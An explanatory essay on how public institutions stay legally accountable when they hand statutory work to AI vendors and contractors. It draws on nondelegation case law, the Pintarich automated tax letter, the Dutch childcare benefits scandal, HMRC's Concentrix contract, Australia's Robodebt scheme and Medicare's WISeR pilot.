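# How public institutions can keep their statutory duties when they delegate work to AI vendors

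## Statutory duties and the law on passing work to outsiders

A statutory duty is something that a law or charter requires a named institution to do. Courts must decide the cases people bring to them, national archives must preserve government records, regulators must supervise an industry, and public broadcasters must keep control of what they air. These institutions have long bought help from outside, including from printers, accountants, interpreters and computer firms. They now also buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems that sort applications, score people for risk, summarise evidence, and draft letters or even whole decisions. This work is much closer to the duty itself than printing is, so it revives an old legal argument about how much of a public duty an institution may hand to somebody else and who is accountable when the work goes wrong.

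A public institution remains legally responsible for its statutory duties when it pays an outside firm to carry them out. The legislature placed the duty on the institution, and a contract cannot transfer it to the firm. The contract lets the institution withhold payment or sue if the firm fails, but a person whose application is mishandled is not a party to that contract, and their complaint is still against the institution. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), after a ten-year-old pupil suffered a severe brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The Court held that the council owed the girl a duty of care that it could not discharge by hiring someone else. The council had taken on the function, and the child had no say in who performed it. This reasoning fits public bodies generally, although the duty in *Woodland*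 came from common law, which judges make, rather than from a statute.

### Getting help and giving the decision away

A town council that must by law decide who qualifies for a disabled parking permit might hire a firm whose software reads the application forms, points out missing papers and writes a half-page summary of the medical evidence. If a council officer then reads the file and decides, the firm has helped, but the council still makes the decision.

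Suppose the software also recommends "grant" or "refuse" for each application, and the officer, who has four hundred to clear by Friday, accepts every recommendation without opening a file. She still formally approves each outcome, but the firm's software determines who gets a permit. This is delegation, which means passing the power to decide to someone else. Courts have long had to distinguish delegation from mere help, and they have drawn the line in different places.

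### The United States: supervision, staffing and reasons

In the United States, the constitutional rule known as the private nondelegation doctrine bars Congress, the president and federal agencies from giving governmental power to a company or person outside government without supervising the recipient. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, traces the doctrine to two cases about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the largest producers and the mine workers of each district negotiate minimum wages and maximum hours for the industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the power went to private businesses whose interests might conflict with those of the smaller competitors they were regulating.

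Congress amended the scheme, and in 1940 the Court upheld the new version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*. Regional boards of producers could now only propose minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change their proposals. The commission also had "authority and surveillance" over the boards' work. Under the test that still applies, a private party may advise, calculate and recommend, as long as a public body supervises it and has the power to decide.

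In June 2025 the Court took a lenient view of how closely a public body must review outside work before approving it, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications carriers pay into a fund that subsidises service across the country, and a private non-profit company administers the fund. Each quarter the company makes projections from which the FCC calculates the share of revenue that carriers must pay, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* explains. The justices upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. They reasoned that the FCC had kept all decision-making authority and relied on the company only for non-binding advice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*. The challengers had complained that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court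 replied that it was enough that the recommendations could not take effect without the agency's say-so, "regardless of how freely given".

An agency that wants to buy an AI system can easily meet this test. It keeps its constitutional authority if an official must approve each recommendation before it takes effect, even if the official never disagrees with the software. The council officer's four hundred clicks would probably be enough.

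Harder cases arise when a private party's act takes effect before it is reviewed. Congress gave a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to propose and enforce national rules on doping and track safety, with oversight by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two federal appeals courts disagree about the enforcement powers. In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit accepted that the FTC had enough control over the rules. But it found the enforcement powers unconstitutional because the Authority can open investigations, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC, and a fine takes effect immediately unless a judge or the FTC grants a stay. The court found that review at the "tail-end" came too late, and noted that a person under investigation might settle to avoid further exposure.

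The Sixth Circuit reached the opposite result because an administrative law judge, and potentially the FTC, can review a sanction, and because the FTC could write rules requiring the Authority to seek permission first. The two courts were partly answering different questions, since the plaintiffs before the Sixth Circuit had to show that the statute could never operate lawfully. Petitions for Supreme Court review were pending on 8 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Neither case involved software, but the disagreement matters for it because a system that automatically suspends a payment and leaves the recipient to appeal resembles the Authority's fines much more than the FCC's quarterly projections.

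A separate American rule, in the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998, reserves a function for federal employees if it is "so intimately related to the public interest" that they must perform it. The Act calls such functions inherently governmental. Standard examples are deciding agency policy and directing criminal investigations. A 2011 policy letter from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, which sets purchasing policy for the whole government, explains how far contractors may be involved. A contractor may develop options or carry out a course of action if officials choose the course and can override the contractor. But its involvement may not be so extensive, or its product so close to final, that it pre-empts the officials' judgment. The letter therefore rules out rubber-stamp approval, which the constitutional test allows. However, it is enforced mostly inside government,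 and a person who loses a benefit will seldom be able to rely on it in court.

Someone affected by a federal agency's decision can often challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which tells courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars without considering a rule that required airbags alone. The Supreme Court sent the matter back, holding that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation, with a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. Under a line of cases that began with *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the agency must also defend its decision on the grounds it relied on when it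 acted, not on new ones its lawyers offer in court.

An official who approves a vendor's recommendation without knowing its basis may satisfy the Constitution, but the agency may still lose the case because it has no explanation of its own to give the judge. For AI, review of the agency's reasoning is much more demanding than the constitutional test, but it covers only final agency action. In *FTC v. Standard Oil Co. of California* (1980), the Supreme Court held that issuing a complaint against a company was not final. Courts may therefore never review a system that only selects whom to investigate, however much trouble its selections cause.

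### The United Kingdom: officials, contractors and closed minds

British courts start from the words of the statute, so if Parliament gave a power to a minister, the minister is the one who must use it. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a civil servant had signed the wartime order requisitioning a food company's factory. Lord Greene held in the Court of Appeal that, because ministers have far too many functions to attend to in person, an official's decision is in law the minister's own. He said the minister answers to Parliament for that decision, and for giving the work to somebody too junior to do it competently. Lawyers call this the Carltona principle.

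A minister cannot leave a decision to others where the statute requires the minister to consider it personally. In 2020 the Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in Northern Ireland in the 1970s, because a junior minister had signed the detention order and the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider the case personally.

The principle covers officials, who work under the minister and can be disciplined, moved or overruled, but it does not cover outsiders. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a statutory scheme gave a local board disciplinary power over London dockers. The board had no authority to delegate that power, but it let its port manager suspend some men in a dispute over unloading sugar. The Court of Appeal held the suspensions void. Lord Justice Denning added that the board could not ratify them afterwards,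 because it could not approve later what it had no power to delegate in the first place. By the same reasoning, where the law requires a body to judge each case itself, it cannot meet that duty by approving a list of outcomes in bulk.

A public body can also keep a discretionary power in its own hands and still fail to use it, if it follows a fixed rule or someone else's opinion and stops considering the case in front of it. Courts call this fettering discretion. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the Board could make grants for industrial equipment but refused them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords ruled against the company because a department handling many applications needs a policy, and may apply one so long as it is still willing to listen to anyone with something new to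 say. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the planning minister's policy was to refuse permission for gravel digging on good farmland unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The High Court quashed his refusal because he had in effect let a colleague decide.

Both cases apply with little adjustment if a risk score replaces the £25 limit and a vendor's model replaces the agriculture minister. An agency may use a score as a starting point, but it acts unlawfully if its officers treat the score as final regardless of what the applicant sends in.

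Ministers who want a firm to exercise a statutory function, not just assist with it, can use the Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994. The function must be one that an official could already exercise, so a power that needs the minister's personal decision stays with the minister. The function must also fall outside the exclusions in section 71, which cover the judicial work of courts and tribunals, functions that necessarily affect an individual's liberty, most powers of entry, search and seizure, and the making of secondary legislation. The minister then makes an order under section 69 that allows contracting out, and authorises a particular firm for up to ten years. The minister can revoke the authorisation at any time and can still exercise the function alongside the firm.

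Under section 72, the law treats whatever the firm does in exercising the function as the minister's own act, except in criminal proceedings and for the purposes of the contract between them. A citizen can therefore challenge the firm's decision in the same way as any decision of the department, and the department cannot defend an error by blaming its supplier. Parliament thereby extended the Carltona principle to contractors, with limits. But Lord Greene assumed that the minister knows, or could find out, how the person doing the work goes about it, and the Act does not ensure this when the work is done by a firm.

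### When nobody has made up their mind

All of these rules presuppose that someone made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a case in which a computer sent out an answer although nobody had made a decision.

Joseph Pintarich filed several years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him an account for $1,156,787.72, of which roughly $821,000 was tax and $335,000 was interest. The Commissioner of Taxation has a statutory power to cancel such interest in certain circumstances, and Pintarich's accountant asked for all of it to be cancelled. Ian Celantano, a tax officer, spoke to Pintarich and the accountant, then entered some details into a template for bulk letters. On 8 December the office sent the resulting letter in a Deputy Commissioner's name, although Celantano had not read it.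 The letter stated that the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this "payout figure" included estimated interest. Pintarich gave the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the due date.

The tax office then pursued him for the interest. In May 2015 it refused his request and demanded $344,604.90, and a year later it cancelled only part of the debt. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the tax office had already used its discretion in the December letter and that the later decision was therefore beyond its powers (AUSPUBLAW, *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, 2018).

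All three appeal judges read the letter as Pintarich had, as an offer to settle the whole account, but they disagreed about whether anyone had decided to make that offer. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expressed it. There was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he could cancel no more than $75,000. So there was no decision, and Pintarich lost. The two judges conceded that this might look unfair and might make official letters less reliable, but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise often.

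Justice Kerr dissented. He thought a court should ask whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. In his view, Celantano was doing his job with full authority, and was no different from an official who dictates a letter, gets back the wrong text and signs it unchecked. Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare, because departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions. He wrote that the expectation of a human mind reaching a conclusion before the letter goes out might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

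Pintarich tried to take the case to the High Court, Australia's highest court, but failed, as Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* reported. According to a later account from the tax office, in Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, the system had not allowed the officer to change the letter's text or its interest calculation. This makes the majority's reassurance look weaker, because the fault lay in the tool's design and could recur with every letter.

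Under the majority's test, the less attention an officer pays to what the system sends out, the easier it becomes for the agency to disown it. If a decision to cancel interest requires an officer to think about it, a decision to refuse may too, and an automated refusal that no officer considered might leave the application undecided. The two judges did not go that far, and they accepted that their general statement might not suit every context. Legislatures can settle in advance whether automated decisions count, so that the people who receive them know where they stand. Section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which Kerr cited, provides for computer programs to make decisions that are treated as the agency's own. The UK's Social Security Act 1998 likewise allows a computer to make benefit decisions, provided an officer is responsible for its operation.

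### Reasons that an institution can defend

The duty to give reasons requires a public institution to explain a decision in terms that the person affected and a court can test. In the United States, the duty comes largely from arbitrary-and-capricious review. English common law has no general duty, but many statutes impose one, and judges add it where fairness demands, as the House of Lords did in 1993 for life prisoners who wanted to know the reasons for the minimum terms the Home Secretary had set. Canada's Supreme Court went further in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). It held that a decision-maker who is required to give reasons must actually justify the outcome, even if someone else could have justified it.

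Ignacio Cofone applies this idea to AI in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, an essay that condenses an article due out in 2026. He argues that courts and agencies still have to defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use an AI system, and that the system sometimes makes this harder. His example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority relied for much of the 2010s on a self-learning algorithm, which picked out daycare subsidy claims that might be fraudulent. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims, but the authority did not tell them why a family had scored high. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

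The civil servants had only a name on a list and a score. They could either start the inquiry from scratch, with the family already under suspicion, or go along with the suspicion. Their role would have looked like a safeguard on an organisation chart, but neither course gave the authority a reason it could defend, because the person answering for the result could not see which factor had singled out the family. The same problem could arise whoever built the model, and a contract can make it worse if the vendor treats the workings of the score as a trade secret.

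Paul Blokker (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal* that the use of algorithms in government exposes a mismatch between existing law and rights guarantees and rapid technological change. That may be true of much of the field, but the Dutch General Administrative Law Act had for years required decisions to rest on sound reasoning. The tax authority had this duty but lacked the means to perform it. *How Government and AI Cannot Be Allied* goes further than Cofone, arguing that fraud detection by AI produced a "culture of irresponsibility" in the tax office, which "explainable" or "human-centric" AI would not by itself have prevented. The warning is fair, because an explanation helps only if the official has the time to read it and the authority to disagree. But that does not make explanations useless, and the Dutch reviewers had none.

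A fraud score comes with no reasons, but newer systems such as chatbots can write fluent reasons for any outcome a user requests, including the wrong one. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, a response to Yee-Fui Ng's book *Combatting the Code*, Frank Pasquale (2025) argues that demanding reasons for automated decisions is not enough now that chatbots can simulate reasoning. Written reasons used to be decent evidence that an official had thought about the case. If the permit officer lets the software write both the recommendation and the refusal letter, the applicant gets a better letter but no more consideration than before.

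### The five checks

The law so far suggests five questions to ask of any institution that buys an AI system to help with a statutory duty. *Governing AI in Tax Administration*, which compares Dutch, British and European human rights law, identifies four conditions for tax authorities: explicit legal authority, intelligible transparency, meaningful human oversight and effective redress. The five questions cover similar ground and add one that matters when a private supplier is involved.

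1. Legal power: does the law allow this work to go to an outsider at all? The answer lies in the statute that created the duty and in general rules such as the 1994 Act or the American test of subordination. It depends on what the firm will actually do, so the permit council may need no special authority for summaries and a great deal for refusals.

2. Who really decides, and on what reasons? Many institutions rely on human sign-off, a rule that a person must approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. The rule alone proves little, as the Dutch reviewers' experience shows. Better evidence is how long officers spend on a file, what they can see, and how often they depart from the recommendation.

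3. Independence: can the vendor or its owners influence the institution? This is the addition, and the worry is as old as *Carter Coal*. A firm may have clients or investors with a stake in the outcome. Its pay may pull in one direction, as under payment by results, a contract that pays the vendor according to outcomes such as money saved. Quieter influence is possible through a default setting or an update that nobody at the institution chose.

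4. Records: can the institution, a court and the public see what the system did? An agency that did not keep the input, the output and the version of the software will struggle to show why it acted. Where the vendor holds that material, the institution needs an audit right, a contract term that lets it or an outsider inspect the vendor's system, data and records.

5. Remedy and exit: can the institution correct errors, and can it replace the vendor? Vendor lock-in is dependence on a supplier that makes leaving too costly or slow to be a real option. Even the 1994 Act puts a price on leaving. A minister may withdraw a firm's authority whenever he or she likes, but under section 73 the firm may then treat its contract as broken, and claim accordingly.

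## Two earlier failures: Concentrix tax credit checks and Robodebt

Public bodies were handing over benefit decisions well before they could buy generative AI. In 2014 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, hired a firm called Concentrix to check whether low-income families were receiving too much in tax credits, and paid it a share of the savings, which gave it a financial stake in its own judgments. In 2015 the Australian government began to claim back benefits using an automated calculation that the law did not allow, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Australian officials kept the work in house and earned no commission, but they removed the human check. Comparing the two cases helps separate the effect of payment by results from the effect of removing the human, although neither is a clean experiment.

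### HMRC and Concentrix

Tax credits supported around 4.4 million families and cost about £28 billion a year. HMRC paid them based on estimated income and settled the true amount at the end of the year. In 2010–11 it lost 8.1% of the money to error and fraud, against a target of 5%. By 2013 it estimated that it needed more than 1,000 extra staff to reach a new target of 5.5%, and public money was short. These figures, and most of the contract figures below, come from *Investigation into HMRC’s contract with Concentrix* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor.

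HMRC first ran a pilot in 2013, paying another company, Transactis, a fixed fee to check claims for children and childcare. Transactis handled only 70% of its decisions correctly, and the contractor responsible for the phones answered 68% of calls. HMRC went ahead anyway and switched to payment by results, which it had never used for tax credit checks.

Under the three-year contract, Concentrix would receive 3.9% of whatever it saved, or up to 6.9% if savings passed certain thresholds. HMRC expected to save £1.03 billion and pay Concentrix between £55 million and £75 million.

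HMRC's software picked out awards that looked likely to be wrong. Concentrix narrowed the list with outside data, such as credit records showing that someone who claimed as a single person had a joint bank account. It then wrote to the claimants, who had 30 days to send evidence, and its staff decided whether to keep, reduce or stop each award. If a claimant did not reply, Concentrix could decide without them. When families renewed their claims in the summer, the burden of proof was on them, a rule the auditors trace to the Tax Credits Act 2002.

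A claimant who disagreed could ask for a reconsideration, but the contract gave that job to Concentrix too. They could appeal to an independent tribunal only after that, just as if HMRC had made the decision. HMRC therefore stayed legally answerable. But as with the American horseracing fines, the decision took effect before an independent review, and a family could be without money in the meantime.

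In the Work and Pensions Committee's *Concentrix* (2016), MPs described a system "stacked against" claimants. According to The Herald's account of the committee's findings, the firm's letters gave no details of what it suspected, which made the suspicion needlessly hard to disprove. In some cases Concentrix believed claimants were living with people they had no connection to.

### What the commission rewarded

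If stopping an award saved £2,000, Concentrix earned £78 at the original rate and £220 at the 11% rate that HMRC agreed to in October 2015. It earned nothing for finding that an award was correct. Over the life of the contract, it selected 948,000 cases and cut or stopped 108,000 awards, while 564,000 claimants confirmed that nothing needed to change. Concentrix still had to pay staff to open those claimants' post, take their calls and read their payslips.

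HMRC had seen this risk and arranged to pay no commission on decisions that were later reversed. But Concentrix handled the reconsiderations itself, so its staff had a reason not to reverse decisions, as the government's Social Security Advisory Committee pointed out in July 2016. When the contract ended, HMRC also agreed not to adjust £6.9 million of its total payments that was connected with decisions reviewers had reversed.

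By December 2016 claimants had challenged 42,000 of the altered awards and won about 35,000 of those reconsiderations, which the auditors put at 85%. They had also won 482 of the 601 completed appeals. Reconsideration alone reversed 32% of all the awards that Concentrix had changed. The share of wrong decisions may be higher, because most people never challenged theirs, or lower, because reconsideration let claimants send evidence for the first time, and stopping an award because nobody replied is a different mistake from wrongly deciding that a claimant had a partner.

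Commission cannot explain all of this, because Transactis had made many errors on a fixed fee and HMRC itself wanted awards cut. The Independent reported that the committee accused both HMRC and Concentrix of setting "strike rates", where a strike meant a cut to somebody's benefits. Commission better explains where Concentrix put its effort and why the phones went unanswered. In the United States, Medicare's WISeR pilot has since adopted the same kind of payment for AI vendors that review requests for treatment.

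### Monitoring without control

HMRC had far more oversight of Concentrix than many public bodies have of their software suppliers. It received performance figures every day, had full access to the firm's data and reviewed a sample of decisions each month, so it knew early on that Concentrix was performing badly. Between November 2014 and September 2015 Concentrix met 104 of 242 monthly targets. In July 2015 it answered 4.8% of calls within five minutes, against a target of 90%.

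Savings had fallen short, so Concentrix was earning less than it had hoped and questioned whether to carry on. HMRC renegotiated the contract and nearly tripled the commission. In return, it got tougher reporting rules and new deductions for poor handling of calls and post. But it capped these deductions at 10% of commission, and they came to £0.7 million, about 3% of the £23.1 million it paid in commission. Deductions for poor-quality decisions took another £2.8 million. Meanwhile, HMRC cut its own team on the contract from 120 full-time staff in August 2015 to 42 in September 2016. Much of this was planned, since many of those staff had been there to train Concentrix's staff or connect the computers.

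The arrangement broke down during the 2016 renewals. Concentrix opened 324,000 investigations and had planned to close up to 30,000 a week, but it closed an average of 6,200 a week between May and July. In August HMRC's system began ending the awards of people who had not renewed, and a fault locked Concentrix's staff out of claimants' records for 26 hours. In the week of 15 August the firm received 48,000 calls and left 19,000 unanswered.

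HMRC's contract staff raised the problem with the responsible director on 24 August, and it reached the director general on 5 September. According to HuffPost's *MPs Condemn HMRC Over Use Of US Contractor To Cut Fraud*, MPs complained that this took three weeks, during which another 45,000 termination letters went out.

HMRC stopped sending Concentrix new cases on 7 September and took back 181,000 unfinished ones. An average of 670 full-time staff a week worked through them until mid-November, which took them away from HMRC's own checks. HMRC and Concentrix ended the contract that month, and 243 Concentrix employees moved to HMRC. HMRC decided not to hire another firm.

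The National Audit Office put the final savings at £193 million, less than a fifth of the forecast, and payments to Concentrix at £32.5 million. Concentrix said it had lost £20.5 million. It also said that people whose credits it wrongly stopped had gone without them for six to eight weeks on average. HMRC kept no figures on these delays. Besides restoring the credits, HMRC had paid £86,815 in compensation by mid-December 2016, less than £3 for each decision reversed.

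HMRC defended the contract as good value. In evidence published by UK Parliament, its chief executive, Jon Thompson, told MPs that an investment of just over £27 million had returned some £270 million, and that error and fraud had come down to 4.8%. But the rate had already fallen to 4.7% in 2013–14, before Concentrix started work. This fits the firm's explanation for the low savings, that there was less error and fraud to find than HMRC had supposed.

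In a written statement recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 14th November 2016* (2016), the government acknowledged that the service to claimants had deteriorated, and a Treasury minister later told the Commons that "mistakes were made". The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's contract with Concentrix* (2017) was harsher. According to Dunton's *HMRC 'woefully ill equipped' for Concentrix deal, MPs say* (2017), the committee called the outcome "entirely predictable" and found that HMRC lacked the capacity to make payment by results work. Revenuebenefits' *Public Accounts Committee Report* (2017) records that the committee also found that neither HMRC nor Concentrix was prepared to take full responsibility.

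### Robodebt and the missing officer

Concentrix's staff could look at a payslip and change their minds. Officers at Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, used to do the same. Each year the department compared the income people had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office, and selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained unexplained, required the employer to give details. The department could claim money back only after these checks.

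The scheme the government adopted in 2015 covered 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years and later expanded to more years. It was the main part of a package that ministers expected to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years. Savings on that scale depended on keeping officers out of the process, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces her overview of how the scheme worked.

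The department wrote to people and told them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or could not explain it, the system used income averaging, which spread the employer's reported total evenly over the fortnights of the employment period, often the whole year. If the averaged figure was too high for the benefit paid, the system recorded an overpayment, and the department could add a 10% penalty. The department then deducted the money from current benefits, took tax refunds or used debt collectors.

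Recipients now had to prove that they did not owe money, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff had left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. A British statute had put the burden of proof on tax credit claimants at renewal, but no Australian law allowed the department to treat a failure to disprove an averaged income figure as proof of a debt.

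### How averaging creates a false debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Under the youth allowance rules, for example, income counts "in the fortnight in which it is first earned, derived or received", as quoted in the High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026).

This example uses an invented student and simplified benefit rules. From July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year, she works full time for $2,000 a fortnight. She earns $26,000 over those 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. In January she leaves the job, starts a course and claims a student benefit of $400 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $400 in a fortnight. She earns nothing and reports no income, so she correctly receives the full $400 for the next 13 fortnights.

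Her employer told the tax office only that she earned $26,000 that year. Dividing that by 26 fortnights gives $1,000 for each one, including those when she was studying.

| Each fortnight of study | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $400 | $100 |
| Benefit paid | $400 | $400 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $300 |

Thirteen fortnights at $300 make a debt of $3,900, and the penalty brings it to $4,290, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but this doesn't reduce the debt because she was not claiming then. If she logs on and correctly confirms that she earned $26,000, the system still averages it. The department did not warn people about this.

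Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, had a year much like this one. She told the Royal Commission that she worked full time for six months and then claimed a student payment. Such patterns were normal. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the inquiry, explains that only between 3% and 10% of recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year, and even fewer of those on youth payments did.

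Averaging would have been just as unlawful if an officer had done it by hand, and in a 2015 trial officers did raise debts this way. Human sign-off would not have helped much if the officer saw only the averaged figure. The department lost the officer's inquiry, in which the officer turned a discrepancy into evidence by asking the employer when the person had worked. Without that inquiry there was almost no limit on volume, and the department went from reviewing 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 letters a week from September 2016.

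### How officials handled the legal doubts

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed it and agreed that officials should work on the change. By 3 March, however, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that left out averaging, said that no legislation was needed and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

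Blame for this is still partly in dispute. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask why the legal warning had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) considered only whether he and five officials had acted corruptly, and cleared him and three of the officials. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled the officials preparing the Cabinet submission. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial.

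Early in 2017, amid press reports of false debts and a young man's suicide, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated the scheme. The Department of Social Services gave him new advice from one of its lawyers that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", with no statute or case to support it. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning and falsely told him that the scheme had since changed to address it. The anti-corruption commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the department, had intentionally misled him. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law.

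Ministers relied on this report from then on. They also argued that they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who should not have had it, and that the system had not really changed. The inquiry found that welfare fraud was tiny. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 76% of the people who had gone through the online system, so it was not a last resort. The 2015 pilots had already shown that only about 40% of people made contact.

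Officials kept receiving warnings and avoided acting on them. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to benefit decisions, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those individual cases but kept using averaging. It did not appeal in any of 76 such cases that Pro Bono Australia cites from Guardian reporting, and appeals would have led to published rulings. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the department never asked for a final version. The Royal Commission later recommended that officials be required to finalise such drafts within three months or record why they had not.

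Human Services hired the consultancy PwC in 2017 to help fix Robodebt, then paid for a critical report that it never received. The records PwC later gave investigators contained no instruction to leave the report unfinished.

Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, forced the government to address whether the debts were lawful by challenging theirs in the Federal Court. The department recalculated Masterton's debt to nil, hoping to end her case, but it also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. In September 2019 he advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November and settled Amato's case, with the court declaring that her debt had no valid basis.

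HMRC dropped Concentrix within two years after work began, partly because it could blame a contractor and end the contract. Robodebt ran for more than four years, and the Australian departments had to admit that they had broken the law themselves in order to stop it.

### The bill for Robodebt

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Justice Beach, 2026). It refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts after its lawyers advised in May 2020 that it was bound to lose a class action. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of $112 million on top of the refunds.

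The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was. In June 2026 Beach set aside the original settlement and approved a new one worth up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. Most people who had repaid a false debt can take a flat $1,750, or ask for an individual assessment if they lost more. The settlement also covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a false debt contributed to that death. About 125,000 people have registered, and the total cost to the government has passed $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The administrators expect to finish paying the individual claims in July 2028.

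## Medicare's WISeR pilot: AI vendors reviewing treatment requests

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people, is piloting the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. Since January 2026, six technology companies have used AI to review requests for certain treatments in six states. Medicare pays them a share of the money it saves when they refuse a request, much as HMRC paid Concentrix. Unlike Robodebt, WISeR requires a clinician to review every refusal, so the pilot tests whether that review makes it safe to pay vendors by commission.

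### What Medicare has to pay for

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, must pay for the care that the law covers, but the Social Security Act forbids it from paying for treatment that is not "reasonable and necessary" to diagnose or treat an illness or injury. It can therefore fail in its duty by paying for unnecessary treatment or by refusing to pay for covered care. CMS publishes national coverage rules for particular treatments, and its regional contractors publish local ones.

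These contractors, called Medicare Administrative Contractors, are private health insurers that process claims in Original Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. CMS pays them for the cost of reviewing claims, so they gain nothing by refusing one. They manually check fewer than 1% of claims, according to a 2016 figure in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

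Under prior authorisation, before giving a treatment, a doctor asks the insurer to confirm that it will pay, and usually waits for the answer. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers sell as an alternative to Original Medicare, use it routinely. Original Medicare had required it only for a short list of services, including some outpatient procedures and regular ambulance trips, as Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (2026).

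The argument for reviewing treatment requests more widely is that doctors paid for each service have a reason to order too many. Yaver (2026) acknowledges this in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, while criticising the pilot. CMS cited an estimate that waste makes up about 25% of US health spending. For the pilot, it chose services it considered prone to fraud or of little value to patients, including spinal steroid injections, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

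The main argument against prior authorisation is that patients wait, and some never get care they need. In an American Medical Association survey, 93% of doctors said it led to worse results for patients, and 24% said it had caused a patient serious harm, such as a stay in hospital. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites these figures in its lawsuit against CMS, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026). Doctors are not neutral, because they lose time and income to prior authorisation, but they see what happens to patients who wait.

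Section 1115A of the Social Security Act allows the health secretary to test new ways of paying for and delivering care, and to waive certain legal requirements for the test. CMS relied on this section to delegate the work to vendors, and waived provisions that might have limited its use of prior authorisation or restricted who could carry it out. Its legal power to run the pilot therefore looks much firmer than Australia's power to average incomes, though CMS later got into trouble over how it had announced the pilot.

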